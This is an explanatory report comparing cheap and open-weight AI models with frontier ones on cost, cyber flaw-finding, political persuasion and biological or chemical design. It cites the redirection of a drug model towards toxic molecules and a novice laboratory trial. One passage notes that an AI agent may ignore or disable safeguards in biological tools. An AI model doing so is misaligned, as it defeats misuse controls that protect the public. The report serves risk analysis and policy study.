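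To decide which models would fit on an RTX 5090, Epoch AI calculated how much of the card's memory was free to store parameters. The card has 29.8 gibibytes (GiB), a unit slightly larger than a gigabyte. Other software takes about 2 GiB, and the model's working memory takes 6.6 GiB when it handles about 8,000 tokens at once. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 15 GiB of working memory, which by the same arithmetic lowers the limit to about 25 billion. The card is therefore least suited to the long chains of reasoning that hard problems tend to require.

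The estimate is over a year old, but a newer model gives a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model. In the data behind Epoch AI's figures for 2026, it scored about 145 on the ECI, roughly the best score in the world 11 months earlier. The margin of error runs from 141 to 151, so the lag could be anywhere from about six months to over a year. The best closed model that February, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored almost 157.

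Osman (2026), a practitioner, expects a longer wait for the newest abilities. In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, he predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already four months behind the frontier on AISI's short cyber tasks. If he is right, those abilities will take about 22 months to get from a leading closed model to a gaming card, compared with four months for people who have a server.

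### Why estimates of progress differ twentyfold

The lag depends partly on how quickly developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. Estimates of this progress range from about 3 to about 60 times a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) says that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Epoch AI's later statistical analysis, based on the ECI, found that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. Estimates near 60 measure catch-up, which is how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to repeat an earlier model's results.

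Much of the difference between estimates comes from what they count as progress. Low estimates tend to measure how efficiently a model learns to predict text. Higher ones also include other things that raise its test scores, such as better data, reinforcement learning and distillation. Distillation and reasoning models make progress look especially fast because training compute excludes the compute used by the teacher model in distillation and the compute a reasoning model uses when it answers.

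The estimated rate depends just as much on which models are counted. An average over frontier models includes both efficient and inefficient ones. An estimate of catch-up uses only the model that reaches a given score with the least training compute, and that minimum falls faster than the average. The comparisons below use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and the newer model in each pair has the higher ECI score.

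| Older model | Newer model | Fall in training compute | Time between them | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.4-fold | 21 months | 2.8-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GLM-4.7 | 7.5-fold | 10 months | 11-fold |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 86-fold | 7 months | about 3,000-fold |

The last rate is implausible because xAI used far more compute to train Grok 4 than other models of the time used to reach similar scores. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but labels the figure speculative. Comparing any single pair of models mixes real progress with differences between companies.

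Which of these rates is most useful depends on the question. A rate of about 3 is more useful for predicting what a developer can do from scratch with a fixed budget. The higher rates are better for a regulator who wants to know how soon someone will cheaply reproduce an existing ability, because people who copy can train their models on the outputs of another company's model.

### The price of a token and the price of a result

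Most people pay to use models rather than to train them, and the price of use has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year because of economic forces and improvements in hardware and algorithms. It also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models.

The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a finished piece of work. If a user can recognise a failure and simply tries again, the average cost is:

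Price per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per million tokens, uses 2 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time. A better model costs $10 per million tokens, uses half a million per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. A finished task then costs $10 on average with the cheap model and about $5.60 with the better one, even though the better model's tokens cost ten times as much.

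Epoch AI found that the average response from reasoning models was growing fivefold in length each year. If the price per token falls tenfold in the same year, the price of an answer only halves.

AISI's cyber tests include both kinds of price. At the developers' advertised rates, 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared the cost of short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

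| Open-weight model and closed comparison | How much cheaper for 100 million tokens | How much cheaper per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | 71 times | 45 times |

Token prices therefore understated GLM-5.2's advantage and overstated V4-Pro's. Either way, the open-weight models were cheaper. But the comparison leaves out every task that the open-weight model sometimes failed, and a stronger model is most likely to be worth its price on those tasks.

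### A short lag can be a large gap

A lag in months says little about the gap in ability unless one also knows how fast the frontier is moving. Roughly:

Gap in ability ≈ lag × speed of the frontier

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A four-month lag therefore means a gap of about 5 points at the faster rate and 2 at the slower one. Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points in early 2026, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI took over eight months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The four-month estimate is probably shorter because it uses a generous test for catching up.

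Some abilities improve much faster than the general index. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind. If the improvement was steady, a seven-month lag meant a gap of about 36 percentage points.

The clearest case is the jump in cyber abilities in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched a model from February on the short tasks. That four-month lag was the shortest for any open-weight model in AISI's comparison, but the whole jump happened within those four months. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as "still significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

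The same figures can't show how long open-weight models will take to make that jump. Researchers can measure a lag only after a model has closed it, so GLM-5.2 shows how long open-weight models took to reach February's level, not April's. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether future open-weight models will match the April gains. The next lag could be longer if those gains came from much larger training runs, or shorter if they came from methods that are easy to copy.

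## Tests of cheap models on harmful and protective tasks

A model can score below frontier models on a general index and still do a particular job equally well. Security companies and academics have directly compared how well cheap and expensive models find flaws in software and change people's minds. Both skills have good and bad uses, since a programmer can repair a flaw that a criminal would exploit, and a persuasive chatbot can raise money for a charity or spread a falsehood.

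### Spotting a flaw in isolated code

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. It gave only a group of companies access to the model, so that they could repair critical software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort questioned whether finding these flaws required such an expensive model. His company, AISLE, took code in which Mythos had found flaws, isolated the relevant function (a short, self-contained piece of a program), and gave it to eight cheaper models along with some explanation of the context.

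All eight models detected the flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens. Results differed sharply on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One model produced a full explanation of the flaw, another produced a partial one, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe.

After a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, AISLE ran six models three times each on both versions. Every model found the flaw in every run on the original code. On the repaired code, the models were right in 6 of 18 runs. Only gpt-oss-120b was right all three times, and three models were wrong every time. A program that called all code flawed would also have scored eight out of eight on the first test, although AISLE's models did describe the right flaw.

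The models were cheap to run, but several were large. gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token, which keeps the price low. The computer must still hold all 120 billion in memory, and at four bits each they take up 60 gigabytes, too much for a consumer graphics card. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters. gpt-oss-20b would fit on a laptop, but it was wrong about the repaired code all three times.

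Fort also reports that small models beat larger ones at recognising harmless code that looks dangerous. gpt-oss-20b passed this test, and most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models failed. But the test was a single short program, and most of the small models failed it too, including the smaller versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The result is better evidence that models' abilities are uneven than that small models have an advantage.

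### Searching a whole file

In AISLE's tests, someone had already picked out the right function, so the models did not have to search for it. Some of the prompts also contained hints. Fort acknowledges that a model working alone on a full program would do worse.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test without that help. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find it. It then repeated the test with only the function containing the flaw. Each model had eight attempts at each version. The table shows the number of attempts in which a model's main finding was at least partly correct.

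| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0–4 | 0 | 7–8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7–8 |

The ranges appear where Semgrep's text and tables disagree. DeepSeek R1 described the OpenBSD flaw correctly at least once but then concluded that the code was safe.

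None of the 80 attempts on whole files produced a fully correct finding, and only three were partly correct. When the models were given only the function, the number of partly correct findings rose to around 60, but fully correct ones were still rare.

The frontier models failed on whole files too, so these results don't show that cheap models are worse at searching. Semgrep did not test Mythos. On single functions, Qwen 3.6 Plus, one of the two models that Semgrep classed as open-source, did about as well as the best closed models.

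Semgrep concludes that a model works better when a conventional program first picks out suspicious code for it to examine. AISLE also thinks the system around the model matters more than the model. Both companies sell such systems, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### Reading everything

Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that AISLE built to make up for weak models with thorough coverage. The scanner sends every file in a program to a cheap model, which writes notes on what the file does, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds. AISLE tested it on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, running each of six models three times. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and did not flag the repaired version in 17 of 18.

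Three models took part in both this test and the earlier one on the isolated function:

| Model | Flaw found, function only | Flaw found, whole file with scanner | Repaired code passed, function only | Repaired code passed, whole file with scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

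With the scanner, the two weaker models missed the flaw more often, but gpt-oss-20b stopped raising false alarms about the repaired code. AISLE counted only false alarms about this flaw, and the scanner may have raised others elsewhere in the file.

GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs with AISLE's scanner, but got it partly right in only two of eight attempts when Semgrep simply gave it the file. This supports the view that the surrounding system matters a lot. But AISLE already knew the answer and had tuned its prompts for that general kind of flaw. AISLE and Semgrep also scored the answers differently.

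AISLE then scanned the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, without knowing what flaws it contained. It used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the scanner's own checks. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising ones with the help of other AI tools and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed at least one. Model fees for all of this, including a similar scan of OpenBSD and the earlier tests, were under $100.

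Fort argues that a thousand adequate detectives looking everywhere would find more than a single brilliant one who has to guess where to start. In his scan, cheap models found real flaws that people had overlooked, but nobody compared them with Mythos on the same code, so the scan doesn't show that they would find more. Fort also says the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's more elaborate system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

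### Where a cheap model can replace a costly one

The results look less contradictory once the work is split into steps:

- Search means deciding which parts of a large program to examine. A cheap model doesn't need good judgement here if it can afford to read everything.
- Detection means seeing what is wrong with a given piece of code. Cheap models often match expensive ones on simple flaws, but most of AISLE's models failed on the subtler one.
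- Checking means telling real flaws from false alarms. Most cheap models did badly at this when AISLE asked them a single question, and better with repeated review.
- Exploitation means turning a flaw into a working attack.

The evidence on exploitation is weakest, because AISLE let the models it tested describe an attack but not build one. When AISLE asked how they would get past a practical obstacle that Mythos had overcome, none found Mythos's solution. Several proposed other solutions, which AISLE did not test.

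Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tried Mythos, says other frontier models found a fair number of the same flaws. But Mythos could also write a program to trigger a suspected flaw, run it, and revise its idea if nothing happened. This helps with checking flaws as well as exploiting them, because a working demonstration proves that the flaw is real. The process takes sustained work, and in AISI's tests open-weight models lagged further behind on a long simulated attack than on short tasks.

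Checking is more important than it may appear, because most code has no serious flaw. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 functions are flawed, and that a model finds nine of them but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It then raises about 500 false alarms, so only one warning in 57 is genuine. If it flagged two-thirds of the sound functions, which is how often AISLE's six models were wrong about the repaired code, only one warning in about 740 would be genuine. (That rate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, which looks less like flawed code than a repaired function does.)

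Someone has to check all those warnings. A company can pay staff to do it, but much important software depends on a few volunteers. Fort blames a flood of false reports for the end of a program that paid people for finding flaws in curl, a popular tool for transferring data. Searching with cheap models can therefore help defenders but also give them more reports than they can handle. False warnings are less of a problem for attackers, who may need only one working flaw and don't have to reply to anyone about the rest.

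### Running a cheap model many times

A cheap model that usually misses a flaw may still find it if someone runs it repeatedly. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success grows with the number of runs, just as the chance of at least one disaster grows with the number of users.

Hacktron, another security company, tested this approach with eight models on a widely used login program. Its own staff had already found two flaws there, labelled A and B below. Hacktron prepared the code in advance and counted how often each model reported each flaw. These are six of the eight:

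| Model | Found flaw A | Found flaw B | Cost per scan | Suspected flaws per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | $79 | 260 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | $55 | 390 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | $10 | 490 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | $7.30 | 180 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $3.70 | 264 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | $2.80 | 78 |

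Two scans with GPT-5.4 mini give a 91% chance of finding flaw A and cost $20, much less than a single scan with Opus 4.6 costs. With GPT-5.4 nano, reaching 90% takes 22 scans and costs about $62, so the saving is small. Those 22 scans would also produce about 1,700 suspected flaws, many of them probably repeats. The costs in the table exclude checking suspected flaws, and Hacktron found that large models were more accurate at checking complex ones.

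Repeated runs don't help if a model can't detect the flaw at all, and Haiku 4.5 missed flaw A all ten times. Runs of the same model on the same material are also unlikely to be fully independent. As Hacktron suggests, Flash Lite's excellent result may partly reflect the company's habit of developing its prompts with cheap models.

### Short political messages

Researchers measure persuasion by how far people's opinions move. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested whether larger models move opinions further. The researchers had 24 language models write 720 messages, each about 200 words long, on 10 political issues. They then surveyed 25,982 American adults, some of whom read a message first.

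A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, shifted opinion by 5.8 percentage points. In the fitted trend, each tenfold increase in size was associated with another 2.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the best models as barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. That is more accurate for the best small models than for the fitted trend, since 2.9 points is half the average effect. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were frontier models at the time.

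Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that stayed on topic and argued for the intended side. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The leading models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so making them larger could not raise those scores. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

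### Conversations and further training

A chatbot can also answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studied 76,977 people in the UK who discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive.

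A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion, compared with a typical persuasive effect of about 10 points for frontier models. The increase was 1.8 points among open models that the researchers had adapted for chat in the same way. Commercial models showed no reliable link between compute and persuasion, probably because their developers had trained them so differently after the main training run. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasion.

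The experiment also tested whether further training could make up for a model's small size. Llama 3.1 8B originally shifted opinion by about 6 points. The researchers then had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect to about 9 points, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations. Training Llama to imitate successful conversations produced no significant gain. In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), Hackenburg said that very small models could be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive commercial ones. But the result depended on a much larger model choosing the replies, so it does not show that a laptop alone could match GPT-4o. A small model might be able to choose the replies,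 but building such a system would also require records of thousands of conversations and whether each one changed someone's mind.

Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and the methods that increased persuasion often reduced accuracy. Among the models the researchers adapted for chat, smaller ones made more false claims. But in one experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama.

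### Against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence of AI persuasion comes from frontier models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared six of these models with people in 18,978 typed conversations. The people included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues themselves and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

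In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come mainly from speed. In the first experiment, the models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 without those limits.

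The study included no small models, but they also write much faster than people, so they might keep much of the advantage. Their errors might not reduce it much either, because participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A direct test is needed to find out whether a small model can produce as many relevant claims.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Someone who wanted lasting influence would therefore probably need to reach people repeatedly. That makes the cost of each conversation more important, but the main difficulty may still be getting people to spend 14 minutes talking to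 a chatbot about politics.

### Faked voices, images and emails

Tests of faked voices and faces suggest that larger models have little room to fool people more often. In the tests Puri cites, people told real from fake correctly about 60% of the time. If half the examples were real, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so even perfect fakes could lower accuracy by only about 10 points. People may do worse on the telephone than in a test, because they have no reason to suspect a relative's voice.

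The tests measure how convincing the voice sounds, but they don't measure how well the program holds a conversation. On a live call, a program that imitates a daughter's voice perfectly can still fail to fool her parents if it answers too slowly or gets a family detail wrong. A better language model might help with these problems, but a fraudster might also avoid them by doing the talking and using AI only to change the voice.

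The first email in a phishing attack, which tries to trick someone into giving up a password or money, is closer to the short political messages. It has to be coherent, stay on topic and make the right request, and a model with 7 billion parameters can write one that does. A longer correspondence is harder because each reply must be consistent with the earlier messages and with what the victim knows about the company. The persuasion experiments don't directly measure success at either task, because they test whether a message changes someone's opinion rather than whether it gets them to open an attachment.

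### Tasks that level off and tasks that do not

As models become more capable, their performance seems to level off early on tasks where a person judges the result and has little time or reason to look closely. A short message or a cloned voice, for example, only has to be good enough to convince. Performance also levels off early on detecting a simple flaw in a given function, because someone else has already done the difficult work of finding which function to check.

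Stronger models continue to help when the result has to work in practice. An attack on a computer either succeeds or fails, and a mistake at one step can ruin all the later ones. Finding subtle flaws, checking and exploitation all seem to be tasks of this kind. Conversation falls in between, since a larger model is a little more persuasive and better training can increase persuasiveness more.

An experienced hacker can pick out the one warning that matters from a list of 57 and write the attack, but a beginner cannot. In software attacks, cheap models therefore probably help people who are already skilled the most. A fraudster with a cloned voice needs much less expertise to complete the scam, so cheap models may help beginners more with fraud than with hacking.

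## Specialised scientific models

Chemistry and biology provide the strongest case that small AI models can be dangerous. Models that design molecules or predict the shapes of proteins take far less computation to train than frontier chatbots, and are usually much better at these tasks. They also do a great deal of good. The dispute is over how much they would help someone make a weapon, and whether they would help non-experts at all.

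### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A structure-prediction model such as AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Design models work in the other direction. Given a site on a target protein, for example, they propose a new chain that should fold and bind to it. *Foundation Models for AI-enabled Biological Design* (Moldwin and Shehu, 2025) also covers models that design small molecules, which include most ordinary drugs, and models that design genetic sequences.

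All of these models produce predictions or proposals on a screen. Someone still has to make the molecule and find out whether it works.

Training a separate model to produce protein structures is easier and more efficient than using a chatbot, according to Hugging Face's *AI's Never Just One Thing*, a review of what different kinds of AI cost. A chatbot could in principle do the task by writing out a protein's structure as text.

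### What researchers gain

In work on pancreatic cancer, these models helped researchers design new molecules, but the process also required extensive laboratory testing. *Phenotypic AI-based design of cell-specific small molecule cytotoxics* describes a search for molecules that kill cancer cells and spare others. Researchers first tested over 11,000 molecules on six lines of pancreatic cancer cells and two other kinds of cell. They used the results to train models that predict which cells a molecule will harm, and a generative model then proposed new molecules intended to have the desired effect. Laboratory tests confirmed the predicted effect in some of them. This is an early step towards a drug, since a molecule that works on cells in a dish may fail in patients.

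Predicted structures can also give drug researchers a starting point. *Role of AI in empowering and redefining the oncology care landscape* reports that the University of Toronto and the company Insilico Medicine used AlphaFold's database of structures to develop a possible drug for liver cancer. Outside medicine, protein design could produce new enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions), sensors for particular molecules, and new materials, according to *Data hazards in synthetic biology*.

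Many of these models are free, and some are nearly as good as the best. OpenFold3, an open reproduction of Google's AlphaFold 3, scores slightly lower on benchmarks, but Hugging Face puts the difference within one standard deviation. Companies and other research groups have already fine-tuned it for their own purposes. In October 2026, Buehler, Javor and Reymond released 12 billion computer-generated molecules for drug researchers to search, along with the models that produced them (*Sampling a trillion-sized GDB-20 database of drug-like molecules by generative artificial intelligence*).

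The *HybridMolGen* paper, which describes a drug-design model, raises the concern that heavy computing requirements will concentrate the technology in rich institutions. It promises a version that needs less than 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming computer has. The paper also acknowledges that the same method could generate toxic compounds, and the developers filter the model's proposals for predicted toxicity.

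### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

The best-known demonstration of this danger dates from 2022. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, worked with researchers in Britain and Switzerland to see what would happen if they used one of the company's models to look for toxic compounds. They presented the work at a Swiss conference on scientific trends that may threaten security. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof.

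In under six hours, the model generated about 40,000 candidate molecules, a figure quoted in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022). Some were known chemical warfare agents. Others were new, and the model predicted they would be even more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers later briefed the White House.

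Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug research, the work therefore showed only that a drug-design model is easy to redirect and will then produce many candidates. It did not show that the new molecules are as toxic as predicted.

Such predictions can be badly wrong. In *A case study of the application of AI*, researchers asked ChatGPT to propose molecules that might act against cancer, then looked for similar ones that were for sale. For one target, a program that simulates how molecules fit together rated these as promising, but a statistical model rated them as much weaker. Only a laboratory test could have shown which was right.

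In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and pointed out that the world already has enough chemical weapons. This is a good point about uplift, because an attacker who cannot make the agents that chemists have known for decades gains little from thousands of further suggestions. A state laboratory might gain more, but the demonstration did not compare what chemists could do with and without the model.

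### How little computation they need

The latest broad survey is Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Few developers reported enough information to estimate training compute, and those estimates range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The top of that range is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and, according to Epoch AI, two orders of magnitude below frontier training runs.

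The cost of the largest runs is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs in the high millions of dollars, but at the rate Heim and Koessler used, it would cost about $700,000. At that same rate, the 10²⁰ FLOP behind AlphaFold would cost about $70. That figure excludes the staff, the failed experiments and the decades of laboratory work that produced the known protein structures it learned from.

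Heim and Koessler stressed how much data quality matters for these tools. Epoch AI thinks the supply and quality of data limit biological models more than computing power does, and that computing power may matter even less for misuse. An organisation with a rare dataset might build a more capable model on modest hardware than one with a huge data centre and only public data. A compute threshold, like the one for biological models in the revoked US order, could miss the more capable model while covering the other.

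Larger models have not come to dominate the field either. The biggest protein language models, which learn from sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, use about ten times as much training compute as the biggest models for narrower tasks such as structure prediction. Epoch AI found that growth in training compute slowed in both groups after 2021 or 2022.

About a fifth of the models in the survey are fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, and 58 of them come from a single family, ESM-2. The developers of a popular base model can therefore influence many later models. Evo 2's developers, for example, left certain viral sequences out of its training data. But once a model's parameters are public, others may be able to restore a missing ability by fine-tuning the model on the right data.

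### What expert ratings found

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and rated how useful 57 of the most advanced would be for misuse. Each tool's score combined its misuse-relevant abilities with its maturity and availability, according to Zakaria, who presented the work in January 2026 under the title *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*.

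| Rating | Tools | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | High concern, action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | Needs a case-by-case follow-up |
| Neither | 29 | No immediate action |

Over 60% of the tools rated Red are open source. Several have functions such as predicting which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The same prediction could help a vaccine maker prepare for new variants, so a tool rated Red can also have good uses.

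The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools have high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. These percentages match the counts in RAND's index (13 of 57 tools, and 8 of those 13), so they are almost certainly the same finding and not independent confirmation of it. RAND rated only the most advanced tools, so the 23% figure does not apply to biological tools as a whole.

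An expert rating records what informed people think a tool could do. It can help a government decide which tools to test first, but it does not measure what anyone has achieved with them. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that outsiders cannot check the ratings because the index does not name the tools. A public list would, however, show attackers where to look. The ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, Del Castello and Willis (2025), who developed another RAND method for judging biological technologies, want to consult a wider variety of experts.

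Other assessments are more restrained about what the tools can do. The US National Academies, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), found that biological models had only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported only "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools in spring 2026.

Specialised scientific models rarely have safeguards. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other models in its survey. It used AI to extract this information from papers, and its staff then manually checked the 72 models they considered notable and every entry that reported a safeguard. Any safeguards they missed are therefore probably among the less prominent models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar figure, 3% of 375 tools. Many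 of these tools may not need safeguards, though. For example, a model that predicts whether a drug will dissolve poses little security risk.

### Experts, beginners and chatbots

Specialised tools and chatbots might help different people. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, rather than helping beginners carry out attacks that experts already understand. If so, few people would be a concern, but they could carry out worse attacks than before.

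Biological tools are hard to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that a user often has to choose the right tool, prepare the data correctly, write small programs and interpret technical results. A general model could help with all of this without any new knowledge of biology. The forum, whose members are frontier AI companies, cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which AI agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

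Many experts therefore worry about language models and biological tools being used together. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the most immediate risk to be that language models and open-source biological tools will together lower the barriers to misuse. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a group of scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned in April 2026 that improving frontier models were already reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. Brent and McKelvey (2025) had argued that the general models of the time already increased the risk, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*.

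Using AI agents to operate biological tools complicates the comparison between cheap systems and frontier ones. If only a frontier agent can operate a cheap biological tool, the company that runs the agent can still monitor it and refuse requests. That protection disappears if a small open-weight model can operate the tool equally well. Safeguards inside the biological tool may not help much in either case, because an agent may ignore or disable them, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

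Most of these warnings assume that beginners mainly lack knowledge, and that a chatbot's advice can make up for a lack of practice at tasks such as keeping samples uncontaminated.

### A trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in the largest public trial of its kind. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to frontier chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. The chatbots' safety filters were off.

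Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy research. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| Result | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
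| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row is not significant. The second narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059), and the third meets it (P = 0.025). But the third row excludes people who dropped out or were often absent, and it covers the only task on which, among the remaining participants, those with chatbots did significantly better.

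The trial had too few successes for its main result to be informative. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect as worrying as a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying this three-task estimate to the internet group's 6.6% success rate would give about 9%, with a range from 5% to 15%. Chatbots may therefore have helped a little, but a tenfold improvement looks very unlikely.

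Chatbots seem to have helped most with getting started. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the chatbot group was ahead at 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones. Chatbots did less well at choosing the right genetic material, and often gave participants incorrect sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, which suggests that beginners learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading instructions.

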